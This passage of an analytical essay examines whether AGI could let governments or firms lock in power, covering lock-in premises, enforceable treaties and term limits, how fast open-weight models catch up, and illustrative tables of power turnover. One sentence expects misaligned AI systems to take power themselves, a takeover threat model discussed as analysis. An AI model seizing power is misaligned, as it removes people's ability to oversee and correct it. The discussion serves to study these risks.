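- **Storage.** Computers can preserve a set of values without error. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 per cent chance of damage, and the damage is independent, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and among five about 0.001 per cent.
- **Alignment.** Developers can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they intend.
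- **No drift.** Those goals stay the same while the AI learns about a changing world. The institution could regularly reset its systems, have them supervise one another, and ban whole areas of philosophy or technology that might change their minds.
- **No undefeated rival.** The institution already has uncontested military and economic power.

The storage premise is solid, but it proves little by itself, because a perfect copy of a badly trained model is still badly trained. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about alignment and drift. They argue that lock-in needs only an easier kind of alignment, because AI at roughly human level would be enough and a government without rivals could use slow, resource-intensive checks without being overtaken in the meantime. If alignment fails, they expect AI systems to take power themselves, so the ruler would still lose control.

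The conclusion therefore depends mainly on alignment and the absence of a rival, and Finnveden and colleagues assume the second rather than predict it. Adolf Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Forethought suggests that rival countries could each lock in their own values if new technology made defence much easier than attack, because none could conquer the others.

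### Promises that nobody can break

The same technology could bind the people in power. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse suggest that two countries could sign a treaty and verifiably build their automated armies to obey it. Such a treaty could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. A country could also irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack, even if doing so would hurt its own people.

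A term limit could work in a similar way. Suppose a country builds its military AI to stop obeying a president when their second term ends, and then to obey whoever the courts certify as the next winner. The president could not persuade individual officers to ignore the limit, and the losing side would have less reason to fear the winner. AGI would then lock in regular changes of leader. Finnveden and colleagues similarly think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting.

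Somebody would still have to choose the rules and prove that the AI follows them. A badly drafted rule about disputed elections would be very hard to correct if the army refused to let anyone amend it.

### How quickly others catch up

A holder can use AGI to stay in power only while rivals lack something similar. So far, leads in AI have been short. Open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, show how quickly the best capabilities spread. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them with the best publicly available closed models, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

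| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 1 September 2026, the four best models on Artificial Analysis's main index were closed and the next four were open. By 3 December, the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models, because no better open model had appeared since its release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of about four months on its own index.

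Frequent new releases also reduce the value of a stolen copy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Raschka's comparison in June 2026. A thief who took its weights then would have had the leading model for at most twelve weeks, until Fable 5.1 overtook it. On 1 December Amazon released a model of about the same standard that anyone could download. Anthropic also made Fable 5.1 and December's leader, Fable 5.2, so a new leading model does not always mean a new leading company.

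Open weights give more protection to those with the computers to run them, such as foreign governments and competing companies. Opponents of a dictator may have none, particularly if the state controls every large data centre. The supply of open models also depends on whether developers are willing to release them and governments are willing to allow it. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

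### When a lead of a few months is enough

Three months may seem too short to secure power permanently. It could be long enough if AI speeds up AI research, because each month would then bring more progress than the one before. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time t is e^(t²). A rival follows exactly the same path, one unit of time behind. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of

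e^((t + 1)² − t²) = e^(2t + 1)

The leader is about 20 times as large as the rival at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2, although the rival is the same amount of time behind. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The leader could use it to buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, build an automated army, or sabotage other projects. In Forethought's account, the leading project might disarm other countries without bloodshed. That would turn a temporary lead into the dominance that lock-in requires.

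The weak point is the assumption that rivals stay three months behind. If AI also made imitation ten times as fast, a lag of 93 days would shrink to about nine. But much of today's imitation depends on access to the leader's products, and a company whose AI is improving itself could keep its best model private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models, so the real gap may already be longer than the public one.

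Rivals who expect to lose permanently may act before they know whether they are right. Forethought warns that excluded countries might steal the model weights, skip safety work to catch up, or bomb the data centres. Control could therefore be most likely to change hands violently in the months before a lead becomes decisive.

### Ten and fifty years with AGI

The figures below are invented to illustrate why the turnover rate matters. They start from a holder of power who has a 10 per cent chance of losing it each year without AGI.

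| Yearly turnover rate | Still in power after 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (rivals catch up and events move faster) | 11% | 0.001% |
| 10% (no AGI) | 35% | 0.5% |
| 2% (only ageing and illness remain) | 82% | 36% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% at first, then halving every decade | 90% | 82% |

Cutting the annual rate of losing power from 10 to 1 per cent makes a holder about two and a half times as likely to last ten years, but more than a hundred times as likely to last fifty. AGI would have to weaken nearly every cause of turnover to reach 1 per cent, because preventing all coups, revolts and invasions would still leave the 2 per cent from ageing and illness.

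A holder of power with a constant 1 per cent annual risk of losing it is entrenched but not locked in, since fewer than one in a hundred such holders would last 500 years. If the risk keeps halving, the chance of survival levels off at about 82 per cent. Forethought calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure itself for ten years can use them to secure the next twenty, and then use those to secure another forty, so it does not need the technology for permanent rule at the start.

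AGI could also make leaders lose power faster. Finnveden and colleagues expect wars and shifts in power to come more quickly if AI speeds up thinking and invention. If each year carried ten years' worth of ordinary political risk, an annual turnover rate of 10 per cent would rise to 65 per cent. That is an upper limit, because elections would still happen on their usual dates and people would still take as long to organise. But even a leader who wanted only to survive until retirement might have to invest heavily in stability, and could then make that stability permanent with little extra effort.

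### Why a state gains more than a firm

AGI would probably do more to keep a head of state in power than to keep the head of a firm in control, at least at first. A loyal automated army would protect a president from most attempts at removal by force, but a founder with an equally good AGI would still need courts, electricity and customers, and the government can withhold access to courts and electricity.

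Fast imitation also hurts a firm more than a state. A ruler needs better AI than the opposition at home has, while a company has to compete with every developer that can reach its customers. A price war could bankrupt the company even if its AGI worked perfectly. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60 per cent as much.

Suppose that even with AGI, a founder faces a 5 per cent chance each year of losing power because the government takes over the company or customers desert it, while AGI cuts the yearly risk from all other causes to 1 per cent. The founder then has a 54 per cent chance of staying in power for ten years and a 5 per cent chance of staying for fifty. A ruler who faces only the 1 per cent risk has a 61 per cent chance of staying for fifty.

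A company could reduce this dependence by building its own power stations and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a company at the frontier might even build an automated army from scratch very quickly. Forethought expects the home government to step in first, which would lead to a hastily set up government project, probably without other countries.
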